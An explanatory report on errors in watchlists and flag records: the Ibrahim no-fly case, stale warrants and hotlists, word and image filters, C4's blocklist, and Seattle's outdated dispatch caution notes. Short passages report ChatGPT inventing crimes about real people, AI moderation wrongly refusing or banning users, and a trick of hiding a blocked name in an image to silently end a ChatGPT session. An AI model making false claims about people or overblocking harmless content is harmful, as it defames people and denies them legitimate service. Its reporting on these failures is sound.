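| List | What Kelley wanted | What his ticks did |
|---|---|---|
| No-fly list | Leave her off | Put her on |
| IBIS, a border inspection system | Leave her off | Put her on |
| Selectee list | Put her on | Left her off |
| CLASS, the State Department's visa lookout system | Put her on | Left her off |
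| TUSCAN, exported to Canada | Put her on | Left her off |
| TACTICS, exported to Australia | Put her on | Left her off |

This mistake is easy to make on a form where a tick means "no", and better training would do little to prevent it. It would be safer to make the agent write a sentence explaining why the person is too dangerous to fly. Kelley did not think Ibrahim belonged on the no-fly list, so he would have had nothing to write and would probably have noticed the problem.

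On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. The airline found her on the no-fly list and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her in a cell for about two hours. Paramedics came to give her medication. A security inspector then told her that she was free to go and that her name was off the list. She flew the next day, with a boarding pass marked for extra screening.

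In March she tried to return to the United States to see a seriously ill thesis adviser. She could not board, because the State Department had revoked her student visa at the end of January. The ticket had cost her about a month's salary. She had still not been able to return by the time of the trial, almost nine years later.

Kelley learned of his mistake in September 2013, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath. The screening centre had decided around the day of her arrest that she should not be on the no-fly list, but evidently nobody told Kelley, the agent who had put her there. If he had misread other forms in the same way, nobody would have known to look for them. Corrections should therefore be sent to the person who made an entry as well as to those who use it.

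### How far the ticks explain her troubles

At the trial in December 2013, the government conceded that Ibrahim was not a threat to national security and never had been. It is less clear how much of what happened to her resulted from the form. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse and Just Security's *A Terrorist Watchlist Error Revealed* both connect the reversed ticks to the loss of her visa. Alsup was more cautious, writing that Ibrahim reasonably suspected such a link "whether true or not".

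The emails he quotes point to a different weakness, the visa office's decision to treat the opening of an investigation as sufficient grounds for revocation. The day after her arrest, a visa official wrote that a stack of pending revocations, including hers, contained "virtually no derogatory information". The official could learn why the FBI was interested in these people only by telephoning each agent, and had no time to do that. In February a colleague explained that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that Ibrahim would probably qualify for a new visa.

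Kelley had always meant to put her in the visa lookout system. Even if he had filled in the form correctly, the same officials could have seen an entry that still gave no reason for listing her, and revoked her visa. The wrongly ticked boxes explain why she was handcuffed, but the visa decision owes more to a record that nobody could test.

In 2009 an agency listed her again under a secret exception to the reasonable-suspicion standard, and the State Department refused her a new visa. Alsup read the classified information behind the later refusals and found that it was separate from Kelley's mistake and, if accurate, justified them. He also pointed out that some legal grounds for refusal do not require the applicant to be dangerous. One covers the spouses and children of certain other people.

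A person can still lose a visa quickly because of a listing. On 28 August 2026 the State Department announced that it had revoked an Iraqi woman's visa after she was placed on the watchlist. It had given her an award for courage four years earlier. Mr. Sanctions' *August 28, 2026* (2026) reprints the statement. Nothing suggests that her listing was a mistake, but a mistaken one could have the same result.

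### Why removing her name was not enough

Ibrahim came off the no-fly list in January 2005, which let her fly to Hawaii, but she remained in the central database and on other lists. In December 2005 she came off the selectee list, and at about the same time someone added her to the lists for Canada and Australia. The government gave no reason at trial. In February 2006 an agent asked for her to be removed from every system because the case was closed and she had no connection to terrorism. She stayed in the central database for another seven months. She was put back in it in March 2007 and removed again in May, also without explanation.

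Alsup found that correcting the central record would not automatically have deleted information already exported from it. Bad information could remain in the State Department's own database, for example. The department had also created a new entry after revoking her visa, to warn any consular officer who handled a future application. A deletion message for the original flag would not have removed this entry, because it recorded a separate decision.

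His order dealt with both problems by requiring the government to search all its terrorist watchlists and records, ten of which he named, and either delete the mistaken designations or add a correction in the same paragraph. Adding a correction suits records that an agency has to keep. The visa office holds its revocation files until the applicant is 90 and has not applied for ten years, so an uncorrected note could outlast everyone who knew it was wrong. Officials also had to swear that they had complied and describe the steps they took for each list.

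If ten databases each applied a deletion correctly 95% of the time, and the failures were independent, all ten would be right only about 60% of the time. If the sender could see which deletions had failed and retry them once, the figure would rise to about 98%.

Under the rules, agencies are already supposed to request removals promptly. But GAO recommended in March 2025 that the counterterrorism centre set time frames for removing and changing the records of US citizens and permanent residents, and monitor whether it meets them. Both recommendations were still open that August.

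### One master record or many copies

A system can avoid stale copies by using live lookup, in which each check goes to one master record, so a correction takes effect at the next check. But every user then depends on the master record. If it becomes unavailable, officers must either stop everyone or let everyone through. Its operator must also give every user access, which is awkward when the users include airlines and foreign governments.

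Exported copies keep working when the connection to the master database fails, and each recipient gets only the part it needs. But a copy lacks any changes made to the master since the last update.

The watchlist combines the two. Agencies search their own copies, and if they find a possible match, they contact the screening centre, which checks the central record before deciding on a response. This protects people well against an outdated copy if the officer waits for the answer. It would not have helped Ibrahim at the airport, because the central record was wrong too.

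Where copies are necessary, each one should carry the record's identifier from the master database. Deletions can then be made by identifier instead of by name, which several people may share. Each copy also needs the date it was last confirmed against the master, so that an officer can tell when to check again before acting.

The master database must send a specific message when an entry is deleted. If it sends only new and changed entries, recipients will keep their copies of the deleted ones. Engineers often keep a "tombstone", a small marker showing that the record was deleted, so that a delayed update or restored backup can't bring it back. Anyone who wants to relist the person must create a new entry and give a reason. Each recipient should confirm that it has applied the deletion, and the sender should follow up with any that haven't.

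None of this helps if the master record lacks a relevant fact. When Ibrahim's eldest daughter, a US citizen, tried to fly in to testify at the trial, border officials matched her to a watchlist record meant to inform decisions about admitting foreigners. The record did not show her citizenship. Officials in the United States worked out within six minutes that she appeared to be a citizen, but they still asked the airline to contact them when she checked in, under the subject line "POSSIBLE NO BOARD REQUEST". She missed the flight. The government corrected the record the next day, while a federal judge was asking questions.

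### Warrants that courts have recalled

The same failure occurs in a simpler form in police warrant databases. A court issues an arrest warrant, the police enter it, and the court later cancels it. If nobody tells the police, the next officer to look up the name will arrest the person named without legal basis.

In January 1991, an officer in Phoenix stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street, saw a warrant for him on the patrol car's computer and arrested him, then found marijuana in the car. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier. The court's clerk was supposed to telephone the sheriff's office, whose staff would delete the entry, but neither office had a record of a call.

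In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), the US Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the marijuana as evidence. American courts exclude some illegally obtained evidence to deter police misconduct, and the majority thought that excluding this evidence would not deter mistakes by court clerks. The chief clerk had testified that this kind of error occurred once every three or four years, but also that staff found three more when they searched their files after discovering this one. An office that learns of its mistakes only when someone complains about an arrest will underestimate how many it makes.

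*Herring v. United States* (2009) shows how quickly a warrant can be checked. In July 2004 Bennie Dean Herring went to a sheriff's office in Alabama to collect something from his impounded truck. An investigator asked a neighbouring county whether it had a warrant for him, and the clerk there found one in her database. She couldn't find the paper copy, and learned from the court that the warrant had been recalled five months earlier. She called back within about 15 minutes, but officers had already arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol.

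The Supreme Court again let the evidence in, by five votes to four, although the error came from a sheriff's office. The majority considered the error isolated negligence and said that reckless record-keeping would justify excluding evidence. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that police need a reason to keep their databases accurate, and that losing evidence would give them one. Her argument is stronger for an organisation than for a single clerk, because a sheriff can have the database compared with the court's files every week. Without such comparisons, it is hard to show that an error was not isolated.

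Under the FBI's rules for its national crime database, an officer who gets a hit is supposed to confirm it with the agency that entered the record before making an arrest. In Herring's case, waiting 15 minutes would have been enough, and Herring was in a sheriff's office when the investigator asked about warrants. The wait is harder to justify at the roadside if the suspect is armed or about to drive away.

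### Recovered cars on licence-plate hotlists

A licence-plate reader photographs passing cars, turns each plate into text and compares it with a hotlist of plates linked to stolen cars or wanted people. Because the cameras read so many plates, police often load the hotlist as a file and refresh it at intervals. A car removed from the master list in the morning can therefore still set off an alarm in the afternoon. Refreshing the file more often reduces both these false alarms and the risk of missing newly stolen cars.

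Frequent updates to the copies don't help, however, if nobody removes an outdated entry from the master list. In November 2018 a plate reader in California flagged a rental car that Brian Hofer, a privacy campaigner, was driving with his brother. According to Hofer's lawsuit, police had recovered the car after an earlier theft, but its plate remained on the list. Sheriff's deputies held the brothers at gunpoint. A stop like this can end in a shooting, a far worse harm than the loss of a car.

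Sometimes a company has to send the correction. In December 2022 the car rental firm Hertz agreed to pay about $168 million to settle 364 claims over its theft reports. Some customers said police had arrested them in cars that Hertz had reported stolen, recovered and rented out again without withdrawing the report. These customers had no way of knowing about the earlier report. Hertz could have prevented these arrests by setting its booking system to block the rental of any car with an open theft report.

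Tests of plate readers can measure how often the cameras misread a plate, but not how many hotlist entries are stale. A police force could estimate that number by randomly sampling its hotlist and asking the owners whether they have their cars back.

### When careful entry is too slow

The strongest objection to strict entry rules is that dangerous people may stay off the list while officials collect paperwork. In November 2009 the father of Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, warned US embassy staff that his son might have fallen in with extremists. The counterterrorism centre recorded the son in TIDE, but he was not added to the watchlist. On Christmas Day he tried to blow up an airliner carrying nearly 300 people to Detroit, but his bomb failed to explode properly.

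The case supports both a lower bar for listing and careful entry. A State Department employee misspelled Abdulmutallab's name when checking whether he had a visa, and so failed to discover that he did. In May 2010 senior officials asked agencies to include as much identifying and incriminating information as they could in each nomination. More detail makes it easier to find the right person and avoid stopping the wrong one.

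The 2013 guidance partly addresses the problem of weak evidence by letting agencies send fragments of information to TIDE without triggering any action at an airport or border. Analysts there can combine the fragments with what other agencies know. This keeps a thin suspicion from harming an innocent person, but it depends on someone combining the fragments, which nobody did in time in the case of Abdulmutallab, who was in TIDE.

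Dangerous people can also come off a list too early. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database* (2016), Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in June 2016, had reportedly been on the watchlist while the FBI was investigating him. He was no longer on it by the time of the attack. Under current rules, if the FBI finds no connection to terrorism, it closes the case and asks for the person's removal. Keeping everyone it had ever investigated on the list would cover a few people like Mateen and a great many innocent people like Ibrahim. A record that alerted only investigators if the person bought a gun would harm an innocent person much less than a travel restriction.

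For urgent tips, an operator can make a temporary entry and review it afterwards. The guidance allowed for this by exempting expedited nominations from having to include comprehensive information. The threshold rule used for fraud holds shows why a temporary entry can rest on weaker evidence. Suppose a flag costs an innocent person $20 a day and avoids a loss of $20,000 if the suspicion is right. Over a year the flag costs $7,300, so it is worthwhile only if the suspicion has more than a 27% chance of being right. Over three days it costs $60, and the threshold falls to 0.3%. This assumes the danger would arise within those three days, as it might if a caller had named a particular flight.

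A temporary entry needs a named reviewer and should expire unless that person renews it. Every exported copy should include the end date, so that the copy expires even if the removal message never arrives.

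## Matching the right person or content: name, word and image filters

An accurate, up-to-date list can still stop the wrong people. Every lookup needs a rule for what counts as the same person, word or picture. A strict rule misses dangerous cases that differ slightly from the entry, and loosening it to catch them also catches harmless cases that look similar.

### Six matching rules

| Method | What counts as a match | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
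|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every character is the same | Another person with the same name | A misspelling |
| Substring | The listed letters appear anywhere, even inside a longer word | A place name that contains an obscenity | A letter swapped for a digit |
| Whole-word | The listed letters stand alone as a word | A medical term with a second, obscene meaning | A compound word |
| Fuzzy name | The spelling or sound is close enough | A stranger with a similar name | An alias |
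| Image fingerprint | Short codes computed from two pictures are close enough | A harmless picture with a similar layout | A heavily cropped copy |
| Learned model | A model trained on examples gives the item a high score | A harmless item that resembles the bad examples | A new kind of abuse |

Exact matching is the easiest to predict, but one typing error makes it miss a match, as a misspelling did in Abdulmutallab's visa check. Fuzzy matching tolerates such differences. A common method counts the letters that must be changed, added or deleted to turn one name into another, and treats the names as a match if the count is small. Turning "Mohamed" into "Muhammad" takes three of these edits.

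Other filters compare how words sound. In 2008 the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name. Māori speakers usually pronounce "wh" as "f", which makes the first syllable sound like an English obscenity.

A learned model can catch abuse in words that nobody has listed, but its mistakes are harder to predict than a word list's. For example, it can refuse a harmless request because of a single alarming word. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's AI has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users can often appeal only through more AI.

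### The Scunthorpe problem

In April 1996 the internet provider AOL prevented people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts. The second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity, and AOL's filter searched for that string even inside longer words. According to Tedium (2016), customer support told one user that his town was now spelled "Sconthorpe" when signing in. Such errors have since been known as the Scunthorpe problem.

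Whole-word matching fixes this error but not others. Suppose a forum bans the word "sex" and receives four messages:

| Message | Substring filter | Whole-word filter |
|---|---|---|
| "Trains to Essex are running late" | Blocks | Allows |
| "The court ruled on same-sex marriage" | Blocks | Blocks |
| "Watch live sexcams" | Blocks | Allows |
| "Free s3x videos" | Allows | Allows |

The whole-word filter lets Essex through. It still blocks the news about same-sex marriage, because a hyphen usually counts as the end of a word. It also misses an advertisement that the substring filter caught, so an operator worried about evasion has a reason to prefer substrings. In 2001 Yahoo's email service was replacing words that attackers could use to run programs inside messages, even when the letters were part of a longer word. It changed "eval" to "review", so "medieval" became "medireview".

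A term with two meanings can cause more serious trouble. "CP" stands for both cerebral palsy and child pornography. Facebook's child-protection filters hid pages that used the abbreviation, and CP Teens UK, a cerebral palsy charity, lost its page for a year.

Complaining to a human doesn't always help. In 2010 Microsoft suspended an Xbox player, Josh Moore, for saying that he lived in Fort Gay, a real town in West Virginia. He explained this, but Microsoft upheld the suspension until the mayor and the press took an interest.

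When a filter flags an innocent name, people often have to change the name instead of the filter. Hotmail at first advised Craig Cockburn to spell his surname with a zero, as a spammer would to get past the filter. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium said it was renaming a fictional god, Shub-Niggurath, largely because automatic filters flagged the name as a racial slur.

### The word blocklist behind the C4 corpus

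Developers have also used word filters to select training data for some AI models. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that Google used to train its T5 language model. Its makers discarded every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. A crude list was good enough for that because a missing suggestion does a searcher almost no harm, but deleting a whole page over one listed word is a much more drastic step.

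Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus with every filter except the blocklist and compared the two versions. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages held 21% of the text. On average, they were more than three times as long as the pages that stayed, as one would expect when a single word is enough to remove a page, because longer pages have more chances to contain one.

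The team sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. This shows that the listed words identified pornography poorly, though the other 69% of pages weren't necessarily harmless, because abuse and slurs can turn up on any topic.

The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed pages, the researchers judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. The filter was right about most of these pages by its own standard, though the sample is small. It still removed a good deal of writing about marriage and dating.

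The gap between dialects was wider. The researchers estimated each page's variety of English with a model trained on 60 million tweets. They found that the blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English, 32% in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. One cause is that some listed words are slurs that the people they once targeted now use among themselves without offence.

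Dodge and colleagues argue that models trained on such a corpus will work badly on text by and about minorities, although they did not train models on both versions to measure the effect. They recommend against using word blocklists on web data.

*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) introduces OSCAR 22.01, a later corpus that filters by web address instead. It uses a list of about 3.7 million adult sites and pages, which the list's maintainer updates two or three times a week. This filter won't catch a medical page on a hospital's site, whatever words the page uses. But the list also includes some social networks where users may post adult material, so the filter can catch harmless posts there. It also misses obscene pages on unlisted sites.

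### ChatGPT's blocked names

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. They soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a fixed filter on the model's output. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's service for software developers, which did not have the filter.

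Hood's was probably the first name blocked. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. In April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and it appears to have done so by blocking his name. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, an American law professor, who says he never sued and OpenAI never contacted him.

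There is less evidence about why the other names were blocked. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* points out that Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about how to make OpenAI delete personal data. Zittrain, a Harvard professor, has no idea why he was on the list, and nobody has explained why Faber was. Techdirt accused Ars Technica of passing off speculation as knowledge. The Ars Technica reporter replied that the filter's origin in the Hood dispute was well established, which seems fair for Hood but does not explain the other names.

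OpenAI said one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name "David Mayer", and it lifted the block within about a week. Techdirt suspects a connection with a theatre historian of that name. He had earlier been mistaken on terrorist watchlists for a Chechen militant who used the name as an alias.

The filter matched its entries correctly, but OpenAI had blocked names when the danger was false statements. ChatGPT could then no longer say that Hood was a whistleblower, and a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not get help sorting a class list.

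The block also gave strangers a way to disrupt other people's ChatGPT sessions. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that a picture of an equation with "David Mayer" in faint type would end a session without the user knowing why. Ars Technica notes that a website could include a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the remaining names. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group that accuses ChatGPT of bias, suggested the following April that Turley's name was still blocked. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a blocklist whose entries have no expiry dates.

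### Second identifiers and exemption records

A name alone rarely identifies one person, so the usual fix is to require another matching detail. Suppose a listed man shares his name with 1,000 other people whose birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years. A search by name flags all 1,000. Adding the year of birth cuts that to about 20, and adding the full date most likely leaves nobody (0.05 people on average). Adding gender rules out far fewer people, since most people with a man's name are men.

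Every US airline booking must include the passenger's birth date and gender. To explain why, *Secure Flight basics*, from the US airport security agency TSA, reports that the agency cleared in advance more than 99% of passengers who gave these details. But if two million passengers fly in a day, as many as 20,000 could still reach the airport without being cleared.

Passengers give up some privacy with each extra identifier they provide. The airline Fly AllWays warns that anyone who withholds these details may be unable to fly, and that the TSA may share them with police and intelligence agencies. A strict check can also let through someone on the list if his record has the wrong birth date or his forged passport shows a different one.

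Some innocent travellers still match a watchlist entry on every detail. An exemption record identifies them as people the system has wrongly matched before. GAO says that a traveller who has successfully complained may receive a seven-digit redress control number to enter when booking. Leyh, a TSA official, told Federal News Network that the system then checks the booking against the agency's Cleared List as well as the watchlist. Such cases made up 21 of the 289 watchlist-related complaints that GAO counted over nearly two years.

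The number only helps people who have already been stopped and have applied for one, and they must enter it correctly every time they book. If the number alone were enough to clear a booking, a listed person could borrow or steal one, so it should count only together with its owner's name and birth date. The exemption should record only that the traveller is not a particular suspect. If it recorded that the traveller was harmless, it would cancel any justified flag that someone entered later.

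### Similar images and the Discord bans

Platforms look for copies of known abuse images by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each picture. An exact fingerprint changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so platforms also use fingerprints that change only slightly when the picture changes slightly. One simple method shrinks the picture to a small grid and records whether each of 64 points is lighter or darker than its neighbour. Two pictures match if their codes differ in no more than a set number of places.

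If the codes were random and the system tolerated ten differences, two unrelated pictures would match about once in 100 million comparisons. But the system compares each upload with the whole list, so with a million listed images, about one harmless upload in 100 would match something. Tolerating only five differences would cut this to about one upload in two million, but the system would miss more altered copies. Real pictures produce more false matches than random codes would, because many plain or regular images have similar layouts.

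In July 2026 Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users, disclosed that it had wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts since May. Discord compares uploads with known harmful material, and its explanation, quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), acknowledged that "similarity matching can produce false positives". A match should only have paused the user's uploads until an employee had looked at the image. A bug made the system ban the account instead and stopped it from lifting the ban automatically afterwards.

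According to The Verge's *Discord accidentally banned over 8,000 people for posting grids* (2026), Discord's chief technology officer attributed only about 200 of the bans to "grid-like" pictures and about 8,000 to "other benign images". *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the banned pictures as grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories, but whatever made grids match explains only a small part of the problem. The totals also differ slightly because Discord's support account counted the latest 200 on top of the 8,200.

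This affected about one user in 24,000, but the accusation could be very serious. One user said Discord had permanently suspended him for child sexual abuse material because of a Minecraft screenshot.

Discord said it had unbanned everyone affected and was working on better safeguards. Other users attached a note to its post on X disputing that everyone got their account back, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) records the accounts as reinstated.

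If the upload pause had worked as intended, the false matches would have been a minor nuisance. Discord could have found the bug much sooner by checking each day that no account was still banned after a reviewer had cleared the image.

### Context checks and test sets

A context check examines the material around a match before the operator acts on it. Running one on every message is expensive, so an operator can use a cheaper word filter first and check only the messages it flags. Suppose the filter flags 10,000 messages, of which 1,000 are abusive. If the check clears 90% of the harmless messages and 5% of the abusive ones, 900 harmless and 950 abusive messages remain flagged. Precision rises from 10% to 51%, but the system misses 50 more abusive messages.

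The harm grows once abusers learn what the check lets through. Someone who finds that medical language passes can write an advertisement that reads like a clinic's leaflet. If 40% of the abusive messages got through this way, the check would miss 400 of them, and the share of flagged messages that were actually abusive would drop to 40%.

Lists of exempt words are easier to implement. Whakatāne added its own name to one. But the exemption should cover only the letters that caused the false match, rather than the whole message. Otherwise, anyone could get an obscenity past the filter by also mentioning Scunthorpe.

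Operators can catch many of these errors before users do by running a test set of known innocent cases before each change to the list. In February 2018 Google hurriedly changed the filter on its shopping site after weapons appeared in the results. The new filter blocked searches for glue guns, Guns N' Roses and Burgundy wine, which has "gun" in the middle. A test on a few hundred ordinary products would probably have exposed the mistake within minutes. A word filter's test set should include place names, surnames, medical terms, identity terms and every false positive that users report.

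Building the test set takes work, and running it can delay an urgent change, though the delay need not be long for a word list. A filter can also pass the test and still wrongly flag many images. If 3,000 randomly chosen harmless images all pass, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million harmless uploads would produce about 1,000 wrong flags. A hand-picked set gives no such estimate and only ensures that the filter doesn't repeat known mistakes.

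An operator who tests a filter only on innocent cases will tend to loosen it, because a filter that blocks nothing would pass every test. The test set therefore also needs known abuse, including abuse disguised as the exempted cases, and it should stay private so that nobody can use it to learn how to evade the filter.

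## Setting an expiry date: caution notes in emergency dispatch

When William Yurek's son called for an ambulance, Seattle's dispatch system matched his father's address correctly, but the caution note on it described a previous tenant. Nobody had removed the note when that tenant left. A service that flags addresses has to decide how long each flag should last.

### The death of William Yurek

Yurek was 46 and had lived in the same town-house complex for about ten years. He moved to another unit there a year or two before he died. His family's lawyer, Mark Lindquist, said that the unit's previous tenant had been hostile to first responders.

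On 2 November 2021 Yurek had chest pains and trouble breathing. His 13-year-old son called 911 at 1:24 p.m. and medics arrived six minutes later, according to the family's claim against the city, reported by Green in *Family files suit claiming man died after fire, EMS crews delayed treatment*. The medics had orders to wait outside for a police escort. In a recording quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Family of man who died waiting for medics to enter home* (2022), a dispatcher tells the police that the unit "has a history of threats" and that the medics need officers with them.

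At 1:37 the boy called again and said that his father was barely breathing. Goldfarb's *Seattle to pay nearly $2M in man’s death* reports that, according to the lawsuit, the operator told him help was on the way, although the medics were already outside, and did not advise him to start CPR. The medics then decided to go in without the police. They gave CPR and used a defibrillator, but Yurek died in front of his son.

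According to the claim, the medics entered at 1:40, after waiting outside for ten minutes. The family's December 2022 lawsuit puts the wait at 13 minutes. The accounts also differ about the police, who, by the times in the claim, arrived a minute before the medics gave up waiting for them.

Seattle was short of officers. MyNorthwest's *Wife suing Seattle over husband's death, 'decisions from leaders' that slowed responders* reports that the nearest precinct was two officers short that day and was relying on volunteers from outside its patrols. First responders told Lindquist that outdated notes were a recurring problem, but that in earlier cases the police had come in time. If so, quick police escorts had been masking the danger of outdated notes, which grew as the police slowed down.

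### His chances of survival

In October 2023 Seattle agreed to pay Yurek's family $1.86 million, according to The Columbian's *Seattle settles lawsuit alleging medics’ delay led to man’s death* (2023). The two sides never agreed on how likely he was to have survived without the delay. The family claimed in its lawsuit that he would have had a "very good" chance if the medics had gone straight in. By the time of the settlement, Lindquist was citing a doctor's estimate of 25%. Mahoning Matters' *Dad died after medics waited outside his home, lawsuit says* reports that the city's expert put the figure lower because of Yurek's past drug use and existing medical conditions.

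The family's experts also said that his chances fell by 7 to 10% with each minute of delay, according to KING 5's *Lawsuit says medics waited for police escort outside home*. If they meant percentage points, a 25% chance would have disappeared in less than four minutes. If they meant 7 to 10% of whatever chance remained, a 13-minute wait would have cut it to between 6% and 10%. On the family's figures, the wait lowered his chances by 15 to 25 percentage points.

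That may be too high. Such rates normally describe patients whose hearts have already stopped, and Yurek may still have been breathing when his son called the second time. But medics at his side could have used the defibrillator as soon as his heart stopped.

### A warning from inside the 911 centre

Brian Smith, a manager who had worked at Seattle's 911 centre for 20 years, says he warned officials about this kind of note in the summer of 2021, a few months before Yurek died. He told Beekman (2022, *Former Seattle 911 manager says he warned city about deadly dispatch problem*) that for most of his career the notes had covered things like door codes and back entrances. Then colleagues told him that people were using them to record threats posed by residents.

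Smith thought it sensible for dispatchers to look up a dangerous person in state and federal criminal databases, which hold records on individuals. But a caution note on an address remains after the person moves out. He argued that this puts poorer residents at the greatest risk, because they move more often, and that a false warning could lead police officers to arrive expecting violence.

Smith said the city suspended and demoted him for speaking up. The centre's director had written that he was on leave pending a review of "untoward behavior" in a meeting. Smith resigned in August 2022. A year later the city paid him $162,500 to settle his lawsuit, but the settlement did not establish whose account was right.

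### Seattle's notes and its dispatch data

The city knew how many caution notes it had, but not how many were about people. The 911 centre's system, which handles police dispatch, had 1,678 caution notes across 282,000 addresses, a rate of 0.6%. A spokesman called them "exceptionally rare" and said they usually dealt with buildings. The fire department's separate system had 3,151 caution or occupancy notes across 211,735 locations, a rate of 1.5%. The vast majority were about building access, but the department could not search the system for notes about individuals.

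There are few enough notes to review regularly. If staff checked every fire department note once a year, they would review about 60 a week. But a department that can't tell which notes are about people can't easily make those notes expire sooner than the ones with door codes.

Garcia's *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (2022) audited the fire department's dispatch system for the city auditor. The department had kept all its dispatch data since it acquired the system in 2003, contrary to state and city rules, and had never set a date for deleting any of it. A department may have good reason to keep an incident report after the warning based on it has lapsed.

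Garcia also found that the department had not done a study it had proposed to the city council. The study would have measured whether notes about premises slowed emergency responses, and whether they fell disproportionately on vulnerable groups. It was still not done in May 2022, six months after Yurek's death. The department agreed to do it, and in September 2023 the *2022 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Osuntoki, Stepper and Alderson, 2023) reported that the department was still working on the auditor's recommendations.

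A year later the city's technology department decided that the dispatch system was not surveillance technology after all. The auditor's power to review the system every year came from a surveillance law, so *2023 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Stepper and Alderson, 2024) closed the recommendations on deleting old data and on the response-time study. The next year's review, *2024 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Bland and Thakorlal, 2025), covers only traffic cameras. The department's decision is defensible because most of what a dispatch system does is not surveillance, but it ended an outside check on whether caution notes delay help.

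### How an address flag decays

Suppose a share m of flagged households moves each year, and that the chance of moving stays the same from one year to the next. The chance that the person described in a note still lives at the address after t years is then:

chance still there = (1 − m)^t

If a quarter of households move each year, the chance is about 87% after six months, 75% after one year and 42% after three. More than half of such notes are wrong about the occupant after two and a half years, even if every one was accurate when someone entered it. The result depends heavily on how often people move:

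| Share moving each year | After six months | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 90% | 73% |
| 25% | 87% | 75% | 42% |
| 40% | 77% | 60% | 22% |

A list contains notes of different ages, so it is more accurate as a whole than its oldest notes. Suppose a service adds notes at a steady rate, and a quarter of households move each year. If the service deletes each note after a year, about 87% of the notes on the list will describe someone who still lives at the address. With a three-year limit, the share is 67%. If the service had been adding notes for 18 years without deleting any, the share would be 19%.

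The formula accounts only for notes that become outdated because people move. Someone who threatened a crew during a breakdown may also have recovered since, and a violent resident may have died or gone to prison. The formula also assumes that flagged households move as often as others. If they are poorer than average, as Smith suggested, they probably move more often, so their notes become outdated sooner.

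### Seattle's new limits

Both Seattle departments changed their rules in 2022. The police policy, added in May, lets a note about a person last between one month and three years, depending on how long the occupants are likely to stay and whether they own or rent. The decay formula supports varying the limit this way. A service that wanted every note to have at least a 75% chance of describing a current resident could keep it for more than two and a half years where 10% of households move each year, but for less than seven months where 40% do. At the three-year maximum, a note about someone in an area with the 40% rate would probably describe a person who had moved.

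Under the fire department's guidelines, revised in November, a caution note expires after one year unless someone reviews and renews it. Crews must also verify the note after every visit, and the department must remove it if the person moves away. The guidelines still allow notes about "violent or threatening" occupants who require police assistance.

Smith's lawyer, Gregory Hitzel, objected that it was unclear how officials would learn that someone had moved. A check after each visit has the same weakness, because the first crew to arrive after a move still gets the old warning, and the delay may kill the new tenant. *Caution Notes in Mobile Enterprise* (2021), from Warren County Emergency Communications Center in Ohio, describes a check that does not depend on a visit. The centre sends lists of flagged addresses to police, fire and ambulance agencies to verify.

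Under the one-year limit, the note would probably have expired before it affected Yurek, since the tenant it described had left at least a year or so earlier, but it might still have been active under the police department's three-year maximum.

The dispatcher can sometimes catch a stale note during the call. Seattle's police notes usually contain a name, so the dispatcher could ask the caller whether that person still lives at the address. The caller usually knows, and asking takes a few seconds, though the answer may be wrong, especially if the person named in the note is listening.

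Flagging people instead of addresses, as hospitals do with warnings in patient records, would avoid much of this. But a dispatcher always needs an address and may not have the patient's name. A flag on a phone number still works after the person moves, but it can end up on a neighbour's number if the neighbour made the earlier call.

### South East Coast Ambulance's markers

South East Coast Ambulance Service, in England, uses a shorter limit and gives residents more chances to object. Its *History Marking Procedure* sorts flags, which it calls history markers, by colour. Red markers are for deliberate physical or sexual assaults on staff, serious threats of violence and hate crimes. Amber markers are for abusive, aggressive or sexually inappropriate behaviour. Green markers hold practical information, such as where to find a key, and blue markers hold medical information.

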